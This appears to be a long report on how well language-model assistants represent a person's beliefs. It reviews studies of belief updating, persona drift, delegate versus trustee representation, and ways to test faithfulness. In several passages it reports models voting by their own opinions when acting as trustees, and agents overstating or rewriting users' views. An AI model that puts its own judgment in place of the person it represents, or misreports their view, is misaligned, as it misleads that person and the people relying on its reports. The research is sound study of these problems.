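Real people often don't update as an ideal reasoner would. When economists gave households professional forecasts of inflation, the strength of the evidence had more effect on whether people revised their expectations than on how far they revised them. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research in which people ignored new information, moved in small steps or became more attached to a view after meeting the opposing one. An assistant therefore has to predict how Ana herself reacts to news.

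Just giving a model the news may not help much. Zhang and Ma tested this with a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events, and had them predict people's answers. The models usually recognised the date and events, but for three of the four, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point or less between these conditions. Perhaps the news hadn't affected many of the answers, or perhaps the models represented what had happened but not what it meant to each person.

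### Simulating 1,173 possible changes of mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They analysed answers from 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, people rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

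Six models then simulated every participant. For each topic, each model received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting stance, along with the same three comments. It had to predict the person's final stance and ranking.

The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.68 and GPT-5.2 by 0.73. Only Llama's predictions leaned clearly in one direction overall, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 mini, for example, had the smallest lean and the second-largest average error.

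Real people often kept their original stance, and those who changed it sometimes moved a long way. The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were usually a single step. Most of the models also predicted too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

The models predicted which comments had persuaded each person about as well as random guessing would. The correlation between their rankings and people's was between −0.04 and 0.02, where random rankings would give 0. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating.

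Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half of the participants rated a statement in favour of universal basic income and half rated one against it. After reading the comments, people in the two groups lowered their support for the policy by 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini's simulated people lowered theirs by 0.54 and 0.05.

The models needed to know where the person had started. When they had to guess the starting stance from the rest of the profile, all six reached final stances that were systematically wrong. By contrast, removing demographics and personality scores had no consistent effect in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. The odds calculation shows why the starting point matters. If Ana's assistant wrongly believes that she began at 0.60, it will put her at 0.86 after the phone call when she is really at 0.63, even if it weighs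 the call exactly as she does.

Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift". In a simulation with many rounds, the model starts each prediction from the stance it predicted last, so it gradually loses the accurate starting point it needs. The same would happen to an assistant that kept revising its estimate of Ana's view without checking with her.

The paper doesn't compare the models with a prediction that nobody changes their stance, which is a serious omission when so many people didn't. The average error of that prediction would equal the average size of people's changes. If 60% of people didn't change, 20% moved one point and 20% moved two, the error would be 0.60, lower than that of any of the six models. These proportions are invented, but Pohl and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the real figure.

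### Following the crowd

Proma and colleagues tested a different kind of influence, seeing what other people think. In the original experiment, people rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, on a scale from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. Twelve open models simulated 341 of these people over three rounds each, or 1,023 cases in total. The models received each person's demographics and personality scores, but not their starting belief.

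The models' guesses about people's starting beliefs correlated with the real ones at 0.31 at most. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, put people's average belief at 1.45, when the real average was 2.25. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognizing the false ones. If so, the models' own knowledge again affected their estimates of what someone else believes.

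On average, the models then changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly related to those of the people they were simulating. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between the change in a person's rating and the gap between their own rating and the average rating they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of those 11.

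These models are smaller and weaker than the best ones now. Each also started from its own guess about the person, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done with the right starting belief. But conformity would be a problem for an assistant that attends meetings. If Ana thinks the council has a 30% chance of agreeing and the other organisers all say 70%, the assistant might raise its estimate of her belief to 60% when she would have moved to 40%.

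### Too much change or too little?

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also understate how much people's opinions change, so developers cannot correct the predictions simply by scaling them down. The researchers interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning, then asked how particular changes would affect their opinions. For example, they asked how people would feel about cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem.

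The models read the interviews and predicted each person's answers. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct 68.6% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have scored 58.2%. People who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time, though that figure comes from only 13 people.

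The main difficulty was recognising that someone would change their mind at all. On health care, GPT-4o was only 49.4% accurate at predicting whether an opinion would change, but 88.9% accurate at inferring the direction of change. Li and colleagues describe the models as averse to change.

The two experiments probably had different results because they gave people different reasons to change their minds. Three comments from strangers leave most of what someone knows about a topic unchanged, whereas the questions about surveillance changed the policy itself. The models may not have adjusted enough for it. This difference means no single correction will work for Ana. Her assistant needs examples of what has and hasn't changed her mind before.

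Using more of the interview raised accuracy on people's current views by up to 5.2 percentage points, but accuracy on their changes of mind changed by no more than one point. When GPT-4o used a person's interview on one topic to predict their changes of mind on another, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 44.6%, not much better than the 39.8% it achieved with demographics alone. Knowing how Ana changed her mind about the tent may therefore not help much in predicting what would change her mind about the council.

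Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with Twitter users. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, they built simulated versions of the users from their posts and connections, and had the small model Mistral-7B update each one's opinion in response to neighbours' posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error was 0.15 for discussions of COVID-19 and 0.12 for the 2020 US election. That was less than half the error of the best traditional formula, but these formulas mostly average neighbours' opinions, which can predict poorly for people who seldom change their minds. The study also measured opinion by how positive or negative someone's posts were, but Ana could write an angry post about the council without becoming less confident that it will agree.

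### When the portrayal wanders

Suppose Ana gets no phone call and her credence stays at 0.30. Her assistant spends an hour discussing the closure with the other organisers, and by the end it talks as though she expects the council to agree. Researchers call this persona drift. One suggested cause is that the description of the person makes up less of the model's input as the conversation grows. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

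In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with different levels of ADHD in conversations of 18 turns. At three points, the model filled in a questionnaire in character, and other models rated the symptoms the character had shown in the conversation. Both scores ran from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the questionnaire scores rose by at most 0.2 points, but the ratings fell by 3.5 points for characters with strong symptoms and by 2.4 for those with moderate ones.

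ADHD symptoms are very different from credences, but the result suggests how a check on Ana's assistant could fail. If someone asks it for her number, it may correctly answer 0.30 even though its arguments in the meeting no longer reflect that. *SPASM* (2026) describes putting fixed questions to a separate copy of the model with the same persona and conversation history, so that the questions don't disturb the conversation. This would catch a change in the number, but someone would also have to read what the assistant said to catch a change in its arguments.

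Models drift less from a persona when they are reminded of it during the conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35% to 38%, while a brief reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method, which reduced drift by 87%, used a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with their behaviour at the start and write a short instruction about what to correct. Giving reminders only after drift appeared worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule.

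For Ana, the second model should compare the assistant's words with her recorded belief instead of with the assistant's first few replies, which may already have been wrong. Summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary is less dependable. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied drift in models' ordinary assistant persona during long coding sessions and found that summarising didn't reliably reverse the drift.

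Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for staying in line with its persona and its earlier statements. This makes sense for a fixed character, but Ana can change her mind. A model trained not to contradict what it has said on her behalf might keep stating her old belief after she corrects it.

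A model's own opinions can also shift during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions without role-playing anyone. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4's position shifted on 27.2% of political questions after it read long texts. Since a model's opinion can leak into its estimate of someone else's, an assistant that reads a persuasive article about the closure might also make Ana sound more persuaded, even if she has never seen the article.

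Some apparent changes of mind in simulated people are random variation, because backstories and other ways of making the simulated people more diverse can also make each one less consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compared such personas with real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. With one model, the personas were 33% to 59% as consistent as the real people, and would have shown about twice as much opinion change as actually occurred.

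### When to ask again

The best remedy is to ask Ana, but how often to ask her depends on the belief. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used 183 questions from repeated US surveys to compare two accounts of people's attitudes and habits. In the first, people keep revising them as they learn, while in the second, people settle into them early and mostly return to them after temporary changes. Later work with the same method and more than 500 questions strongly favours the second account.

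Settled attitudes can still change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Ana's assistant could therefore wait a year or more before asking about her general political outlook again, or ask sooner if something important happens to her.

Beliefs about particular events need much more frequent checks. Only about a quarter of the economic probabilities in the New York Fed's survey were identical a month later, and a new weather forecast can change Ana's view of Saturday within minutes. The assistant should ask again whenever relevant news arrives and shortly before anyone uses the answer. If it has saved the date of her last answer and what she had seen by then, it can tell which news she might not have seen.

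When it can't reach her, it should report the old number with its date and widen the range around it. Suppose the assistant knows that the council was going to phone Ana on Tuesday if it needed a map, but doesn't know whether it did. Say the chance of a call is 80% if the council is going to agree and 20% if it isn't. From Ana's point of view on Monday, the overall chance of a call was

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38.

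If the call came, her credence is now 0.63. If it didn't, the silence is evidence against the closure, and her credence has fallen to about 0.10. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.30, so that remains the assistant's best single estimate, even though Ana almost certainly no longer holds it. The assistant should say, "Ana thought 30% on Monday, but she may have heard from the council since, and could now be as low as 10% or as high as 63%." If the organisers' decision depends on whether she is above 50%, there is a 38% chance that they would get this wrong by relying on the old number, so they have good reason to try phoning her.

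Many beliefs have no single event to wait for, so the assistant can set the range using how much Ana's answers have changed in the past. If they typically move by 5 points in a week, and each week's change is unrelated to the others, they will typically move by about 10 points over four weeks. This movement grows with the square root of the time, so the range should widen quickly at first and then more slowly.

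### Could asking change her mind?

Asking people about a belief can change it. Kim and Binder (2023) found that people who repeatedly take a survey about inflation tend to report lower expectations and become less uncertain, perhaps because the questions prompt them to look things up. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) puts the difference in expected inflation between people's first and third surveys at about two percentage points.

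This makes regular participants less representative of the public, which is a problem for economists. Ana's assistant should still report her new answer, because it is what she now believes. But if the assistant asks her about the council every morning, she may start following council business she would otherwise have ignored.

Telling Ana what she supposedly thinks carries a greater risk, because talking to a model can change a person's opinion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), some people and some models changed their stance while talking to each other, most often early in the conversation. Researchers don't seem to have tested what happens when a model describes someone's own view to them. But if Ana hasn't thought about the council for a week and her assistant says, "You're at about 46%, aren't you?", she might well agree, and the assistant would then record that it had been right.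 It should ask for her number before showing her its own estimate.

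## Should a representative reproduce a person's mistakes?

Suppose Ana tells her assistant that rain on Saturday is 70% likely. She is going by Monday's forecast, but the assistant has seen Thursday's, which puts the chance at 20%. Ana can't be reached now, and the other organisers want to know what she thinks. Should the assistant still say 70%?

People can also be overconfident or hold contradictory beliefs, as Ana did when her two answers about rain added up to 1.15. A capable model will often detect such errors, and its designers have to decide how it should handle them.

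### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about elected representatives. A delegate expresses the views of the people they represent, while a trustee uses their own judgment about what is best for those people. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in a 1774 speech, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models.

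On the delegate view, the assistant should report 0.70. The organisers asked what Ana thinks, and she is the authority on that even when she is wrong about the weather.

On the trustee view, the model should use 0.20. This assumes that Ana cares more about a good decision on the tent than about the others hearing her number, and that the model's estimate is better than hers. The view is more plausible for actions than for reports. The model might serve Ana well by voting against the tent, but if it says "Ana thinks 20%", that statement is false.

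A compromise is to give both numbers and let Ana revise hers. The assistant could say, "Ana told me 70%, based on Monday's forecast. I've seen a newer one and would say 20%. I'll let her know." This takes more of everyone's attention, and it works fully only if Ana can reply.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) used a similar rule for AI agents that represented 746 people in discussions about how to divide a budget. Each agent had instructions never to attribute to its person a view they hadn't expressed. If the agent encountered strong evidence against the person's reasons, it could say what the person might now think, but not that they had changed their mind. Ana's assistant could likewise say, "She would probably lower her estimate from 70% if she saw the new forecast."

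A trustee that exaggerates Ana's view to get her a better result may do worse than one that states it accurately. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents that accurately stated their person's preferred budget moved the group's budget towards it more than agents that exaggerated.

### A patient who expects a cure

Cruz-Castellanos, Jiménez-Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, asked 298 people in Spain with advanced, inoperable lung cancer how likely their treatment was to cure them. The highest option, 76–100%, was chosen by 58% of patients, but their oncologists chose it for only 6% of them. *Perioperative Expectations of Patients Undergoing Gastrointestinal Surgery for Cancer* describes a similar gap in another survey, where over 80% of patients expected to live more than five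 years but surgeons expected 32% to.

Some patients may have been expressing a hope rather than a belief, so an assistant should be careful about taking such an answer literally. But suppose Maria really believes her chance of a cure is 0.80, while her oncologist puts it at 0.10. She has told her assistant that she would accept a harsh treatment only if the chance of a cure were above 0.30.

If the assistant could consent for Maria, then as a delegate it would accept the treatment because of a belief that is probably wrong. As a trustee it would refuse. Maria might refuse too if she accepted the oncologist's estimate, but she would have no say. On the middle view, the assistant tells the oncologist Maria's estimate and her cut-off. The oncologist can then see that her consent depends on the probability they disagree about, and talk to her before treatment starts.

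The assistant shouldn't simply tell Maria its own estimate. Cruz-Castellanos and colleagues report that in their earlier research, patients with a realistic understanding of their prognosis had more anxiety and depression. They also cite a Brazilian study in which 87.6% of patients with advanced cancer wanted to know their prognosis, but only 35.2% said anyone had told them. The assistant can ask Maria whether she wants to discuss the odds, and with whom.

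If Maria loses the capacity to decide, she can no longer revise her belief. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for the relatives who then usually decide. Under "substituted judgment", they choose what the patient would have chosen, and under "best interests", they choose what is best for the patient's wellbeing. These resemble the delegate and trustee views, respectively.

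However, substituted judgment doesn't require relatives to repeat Maria's mistake. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that it means making the decision the patient would make in the current circumstances if able. Maria would presumably hear the current prognosis before deciding, so her relatives should combine her cut-off of 0.30 with the doctors' estimate. They should also consider whether she would have believed the doctors.

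Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose using a language model trained on an incapacitated patient's own data to help relatives decide for the patient. A prototype that other researchers built with somewhat different methods predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which its developers describe as at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. Nobody can ask the patient at that point whether a prediction is right. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion to have the model draft the patient's instructions in advance, while the patient can still correct them. The draft could include the beliefs behind each choice, so someone can check whether those beliefs were correct.

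### A voter with an unpopular belief

Dan thinks there is a 60% chance that fluoride in the town's water does more harm than good, although most experts consider it safe and effective. If the council asks what residents believe, his assistant should report 60%. The council may want to know how many people are worried, and if assistants instead gave their own judgment, as trustees would, it could look as if nobody is.

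Voting is harder, because Dan's neighbours drink the water too. A trustee would vote to keep the fluoride, while a delegate would probably vote to remove it. On the middle view, the assistant sends Dan the evidence before the deadline and then votes as he instructs, though his neighbours can still outvote him.

Fulay and colleagues tested how far trustees depart from the people they represent. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 American voters, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted for each of them on a range of policies. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well "yes" and "no" would serve that person in each of the next six five-year periods. It then chose the option with the higher total,

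u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first period and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose "yes" scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and "no" scores 60, 60, 55, 50, 50 and 50. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 325. If α is 0.5, "no" wins by about 115 to 95. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.)

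They also asked each model for its own opinion, without a voter profile. The table shows how often the votes matched that opinion on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

| | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
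| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

All four models voted more in line with their own opinions when they acted as trustees. The change was much larger for Republicans, whose predicted views differed most from the models' opinions.

The study also included five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride. Trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among trustees. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all five topics, so the trustees' votes may just reflect those opinions. The experiment therefore can't show that trustees override a person's opinion only when the model's opinion is good enough to justify it.

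The voters were also invented, so the study compares the trustees' votes with predicted views rather than real people's views. Its scores don't separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. A trustee might vote against Dan's wishes because it disagrees with him about fluoride, or because it thinks he should care more about the distant future. Correcting a factual error would justify overriding him only in the first case.

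### Do people correct their representatives?

The middle view depends on people checking what their representatives say. Low and colleagues report that on Habermolt, the website where AI agents post opinions for their users, only 8 of the 91 users with posted opinions had ever revised one.

The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649), which gives some reason to doubt that all the opinions were accurate.

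When users did explain what was wrong, they often said the agent had overstated their view. One changed "essential" to "supporting", and another changed "always" to "generally". The site's instructions probably contributed, since they told agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging. An agent that followed them could make a credence of 0.60 sound like certainty. This evidence comes from only 12 exchanges, and about half of the criticisms followed an email asking users to review particular posts.

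In three of the exchanges, the user gave up without saving a new version. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government.

Habermolt also doesn't record whether a user revised an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because the user had changed their mind. When Ana revises an opinion, her assistant should ask which it was. If it misunderstood her, it may need to correct what it has already told other people, whereas if she changed her mind, its earlier reports were right when it made them.

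People may also approve of an agent that misrepresents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent their views on household energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on new questions, the agents gave strong answers more often than the people did, and never chose a neutral answer, though the people sometimes did. One participant complained that their agent had missed their "50/50 grey area view". Others preferred their agent's answer to their own and sometimes adopted it. Each participant saw only one agent, so they couldn't notice that the agents were rather similar.

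*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave people a choice between two agents, one based on their stated preferences and the other on their choices. Among people for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected from guessing. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent is faithful. It's probably better to show Ana a specific claim, such as "I told them you were at 70%", than to ask whether she is happy with her assistant.

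Low participation is also a reason some people want AI representatives. Investment funds usually vote at company meetings on behalf of their investors. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes that a model learn each investor's preferences and estimate the probability that they would support a proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, giving more weight to people with more money invested. Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct their representative.

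The proposal also suggests that models could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. That would make the representative more like a trustee. Researchers can check a prediction of someone's actual vote, but they can't check this kind directly because the better-informed investor doesn't exist. The closest available test would be to show the real investor the prediction and the reasons for it, and see whether they agree.

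### When an error changes the decision

People can't check everything, so an assistant needs to know which questions are worth asking. Suppose it can buy Ana a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if it rains. If her credence in rain is c, her expected profit is 100c − 60 dollars, so the assistant should buy the ticket if c is above 0.60.

| Ana's credence | Assistant's estimate of it | What the assistant does | Value of the ticket to Ana |
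|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65 | Buys | −$5 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | Buys | $35 |

In the first case, an error of 0.10 makes the assistant buy a ticket that Ana expects to lose money on. In the second, the error is twice as large but doesn't affect the decision, because she would want the ticket at either probability.

Suppose the assistant thinks Ana's credence is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.75. If it buys without asking, the expected value to her is $5, the average of −$5 and $15. If it asks first, it buys only if she says 0.75, and the expected value rises to $7.50. Asking is therefore worth $2.50. If her credence were equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.95, asking would be worth nothing, though the assistant would be just as unsure of her number. If the ticket cost $6,000 and paid $10,000, asking in the first case would be worth $250.

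*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule that a model should ask the user a question when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of answering. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

Asking first may be unnecessary if the person can easily correct the assistant afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes this into account. But a language model played the user in the experiments, and Habermolt's users rarely corrected anything. The assistant can post a mild opinion for Ana and fix it later, but it should ask before placing a bet that she can't cancel.

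The assistant may also need to consult Ana when it knows exactly what she believes. Suppose her credence is 0.55 but the assistant's own estimate is 0.90. The ticket loses $5 on average by her number and gains $30 by the assistant's. The assistant should explain why it disagrees and ask whether she still wants to turn the ticket down. If its estimate were 0.58, the disagreement wouldn't affect the decision, and it wouldn't need to ask her. If she doesn't reply in time, it should act on her number, unless she has told it to use its own judgment. Some people will want a trustee for certain decisions and should be able to choose one.

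### Correcting people without telling them

One objection is that Ana's mistakes aren't part of who she is. She has no attachment to Monday's forecast and would welcome a correction to it, just as she would to an error in her arithmetic. On this view, an assistant that replaces her 0.70 with 0.20 represents her better than one that repeats a number she would soon abandon.

Ana might well accept the correction, but if the assistant makes it silently, the organisers can't see that she disagreed. Suppose the four organisers disagree about the rain, but their assistants all use the same model. If each assistant substitutes the model's estimate, all four report 20%. The organisers could then mistake one estimate repeated four times for strong agreement between four independent people.

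Ana may have relied on an old forecast, but she may also know that showers often hit the high street when the forecast for the wider area is dry. If the organisers never heard her number, they would have no reason to ask her about this or to question the model, even if it was wrong. Models' own opinions can already bias their estimates of other people's beliefs, and deliberate correction would add to that bias. The people whose views differ most from the model's would lose the most, as the Republican voters did in the trustee experiment.

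Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this. Organisers who only want the best forecast can use the assistant's 0.20 and will also know that someone should tell Ana about the new forecast.

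## How could faithfulness be tested?

A convincing test of whether the assistant represents Ana's beliefs needs many questions, because one correct answer could be luck. It also needs a record of what she believed before she saw the assistant's estimates. If the assistant says she thinks rain is 70% likely and the organisers then ask her whether that's right, she might agree with any reasonable number. The test should also compare the assistant's estimates with simpler predictions.

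### A test in six steps

Researchers have used several of the steps below, but nobody seems to have combined them to test how well a model represents a particular person's credences.

1. Choose questions that Ana hasn't answered anywhere in the assistant's records, preferably about events that haven't happened yet. Peng and colleagues did something similar when they tested digital twins on new studies.
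2. Have the assistant record its estimate of Ana's credence, a range around that estimate and its own credence in the event, all before she answers. This order is a proposal. In most existing studies, people had already answered, and the researchers kept their answers out of the prompt.
3. Ask Ana for her credences in private, and pay her according to a proper scoring rule. Surveys have collected probabilities from thousands of people, and economists often pay people to report their beliefs honestly. Using such paid reports to grade a model's account of someone is a proposal.
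4. Ask her the same questions again about two weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with their survey. A useful addition would be to ask whether she has learned anything relevant in the meantime.
5. Compare the assistant's estimates with her answers and with several simple baselines. Ahn and colleagues did this for survey answers, and Huang and colleagues did it for probabilities.
6. Check whether the estimates fit together, change when her beliefs change and match what she does. Researchers have run tests of this kind on models' own beliefs. Applying them to a model's account of a person is mostly a proposal.

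Step 3 has to be private because Ana might adjust her answer if she heard the other organisers' views. If she dislikes risk, a cash reward for accuracy can draw her answers towards 50%. In theory, letting her score determine her chance of winning a fixed prize prevents this. Rewarding accuracy also gives her a reason to look up the forecast, so she should answer within a few minutes from what she already knows. Some questions, such as whether a scientific theory is true, may never be settled, and for those she can only be asked without a reward for accuracy.

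Ana's repeated answers in step 4 show how much of the assistant's apparent error is noise in her answers. Suppose the assistant's average squared error is 0.050, and the average squared difference between her first and second answers is 0.040. If she hasn't changed her mind and the noise in her two answers is unrelated, each answer contributes half of that difference, or 0.020. The assistant's average squared error about her underlying credences is then 0.050 − 0.020 = 0.030.

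### What the assistant has to beat

An average error of 0.12 might be impressive or useless, depending on what someone could achieve without the assistant. Five baselines help show which.

| Baseline | What it predicts for Ana | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | Other people's average answer | The assistant has information about how she differs from them |
| Last answer | What she said last time | It can predict how her belief has changed |
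| Regression | What a formula predicts from the same records | It uses those records well |
| Another person's persona | What the assistant would say for someone else | Its estimates depend on who she is |
| The model's own credence | What the model itself believes | It isn't just reporting its own view |

The item mean has to leave out Ana's own answer, because otherwise the baseline would be calculated partly from the answer it is supposed to predict. If the four organisers' credences in rain are 0.70, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30, the average is 0.40 with Ana's 0.70 included and 0.30 without it.

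Ana's last answer is available only if someone has asked her the question before, but it can be very hard to beat, as the household survey showed. The regression needs other people's answers to the same question, so researchers can calculate it in a study even though Ana's assistant usually couldn't.

For the fourth baseline, Ahn and colleagues used other participants in the same study. A harder baseline would use someone of Ana's age, occupation and politics. If the assistant's estimates for that person match Ana's beliefs as well as its estimates for Ana do, it has learned mostly about people like her.

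The comparison with the model's own credence works best on questions where the person and the model disagree. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.70, the model's own is 0.20, and the model estimates hers at 0.45, halfway between the two. On one question, this could be a sensible guess based on little evidence. If the model's estimates fall between its credence and hers on most questions, including those she has written about clearly, its own opinion is probably biasing its estimates.

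### What each measure rewards

Suppose three stallholders, Ella, Farid and Grace, have credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that the fair will make a profit. One model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Another predicts 0.5 for Ella, 0.8 for Farid and 1.0 for Grace.

| Measure | 0.5 for everyone | 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average squared error | 0.060 | 0.073 |
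| Correlation across people | Undefined | 0.99 |
| Average too high by | 0 | 0.27 |

The first model has the smaller error, although it can't tell the three people apart. The second ranks them correctly but makes everyone seem too optimistic. If researchers subtracted its average excess of 0.27 from each prediction, its average absolute error would fall to about 0.04. They need some people's real credences to estimate that correction.

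A study should therefore report both error and correlation. Error matters most to Ana, who wants the organisers to hear the right number. Correlation helps the model's developers because it shows whether the model has information about individuals that a correction could make usable.

A miss of nine percentage points gives the same absolute error anywhere on the probability scale. For rare events, it may be better to measure the error in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

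| | Credence 0.50, estimate 0.59 | Credence 0.01, estimate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Log-odds error | 0.36 | 2.40 |

In the second case, the assistant has multiplied the person's odds by 11. If the event is a wind strong enough to close the fair, the organisers might buy insurance if they thought its probability was 10%, but wouldn't consider it at 1%. But log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, and people often give those answers. Researchers would need to decide in advance how to treat these answers, for example by counting a 0 as 0.005.

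Another measure is how much worse the person's expected Brier score becomes when the assistant states the wrong number for them. As the calculation with Ana's forecast showed, this loss is the square of the assistant's error, (p − r)², where p is the person's credence and r is the number the assistant states. For Ella, p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, so the loss is 0.09. The loss depends only on these two numbers, so it can be calculated without knowing whether the fair makes a profit. Because the error is squared, an error of 0.30 produces nine times the loss of an error of 0.10.

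The ranges from step 2 should be checked separately for coverage, the share of ranges that contain the number the person reports. For 80% ranges, coverage should be about 80%. Width matters as well, because very wide ranges would push coverage to 100%. One scoring rule for 80% ranges starts with the width and, if the reported number falls outside the range, adds ten times its distance from the nearest end. Lower scores are better. Suppose the assistant gives a range of 0.60 to 0.80 for Ana. If she reports 0.70, the range scores 0.20. If she reports 0.55, it scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70. A range from 0 to 1 always scores 1.

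### Fourteen models that answer in probabilities

In *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026), models ranked people somewhat better than chance but got the numbers wrong, like the model that made all three stallholders too optimistic. The study tested 14 models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. It used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had rated 68 statements about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The models received 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education, position and how intense recent changes at their organisation had been.

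The models' probabilities describe how likely a person is to give each answer, not the person's own credences. Researchers could score predictions of credences in the same way, for instance by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into ten ranges.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the ranked probability score. For each point on the scale, it takes the forecast probability that the person's answer is at or below that point, subtracts 1 if the answer was at or below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. A forecast that puts most of its probability on 4 therefore gets a smaller penalty when the person answers 5 than when they answer 1. Like the Brier score, the ranked probability score is strictly proper.

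The main baseline was how often 163 other survey respondents gave each answer. It is a version of the item mean that keeps the whole distribution of answers.

| Forecast | Error compared with other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the 11 facts | 1.0% lower |
| The 14 models | 6% to 55% higher |
| Every answer equally likely | 42% higher |
| The models' forecasts, rounded to one answer | 48% to 105% higher |

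Every model did worse than the baseline of answer frequencies, and two did worse than treating all answers as equally likely. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging people in general. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a model's average forecast for everyone, the error was still 7% to 51% higher than the baseline's, about as high as with the individual forecasts.

The forecasts contained some information about individuals. They ranked people about as well as the regression, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 against the regression's 0.15, but they differed too much from person to person. The researchers then mixed each model's forecast with the answer frequencies, choosing the proportions that worked best on other people. These mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25% and performed between 0.5% worse and 0.9% better than the frequencies alone.

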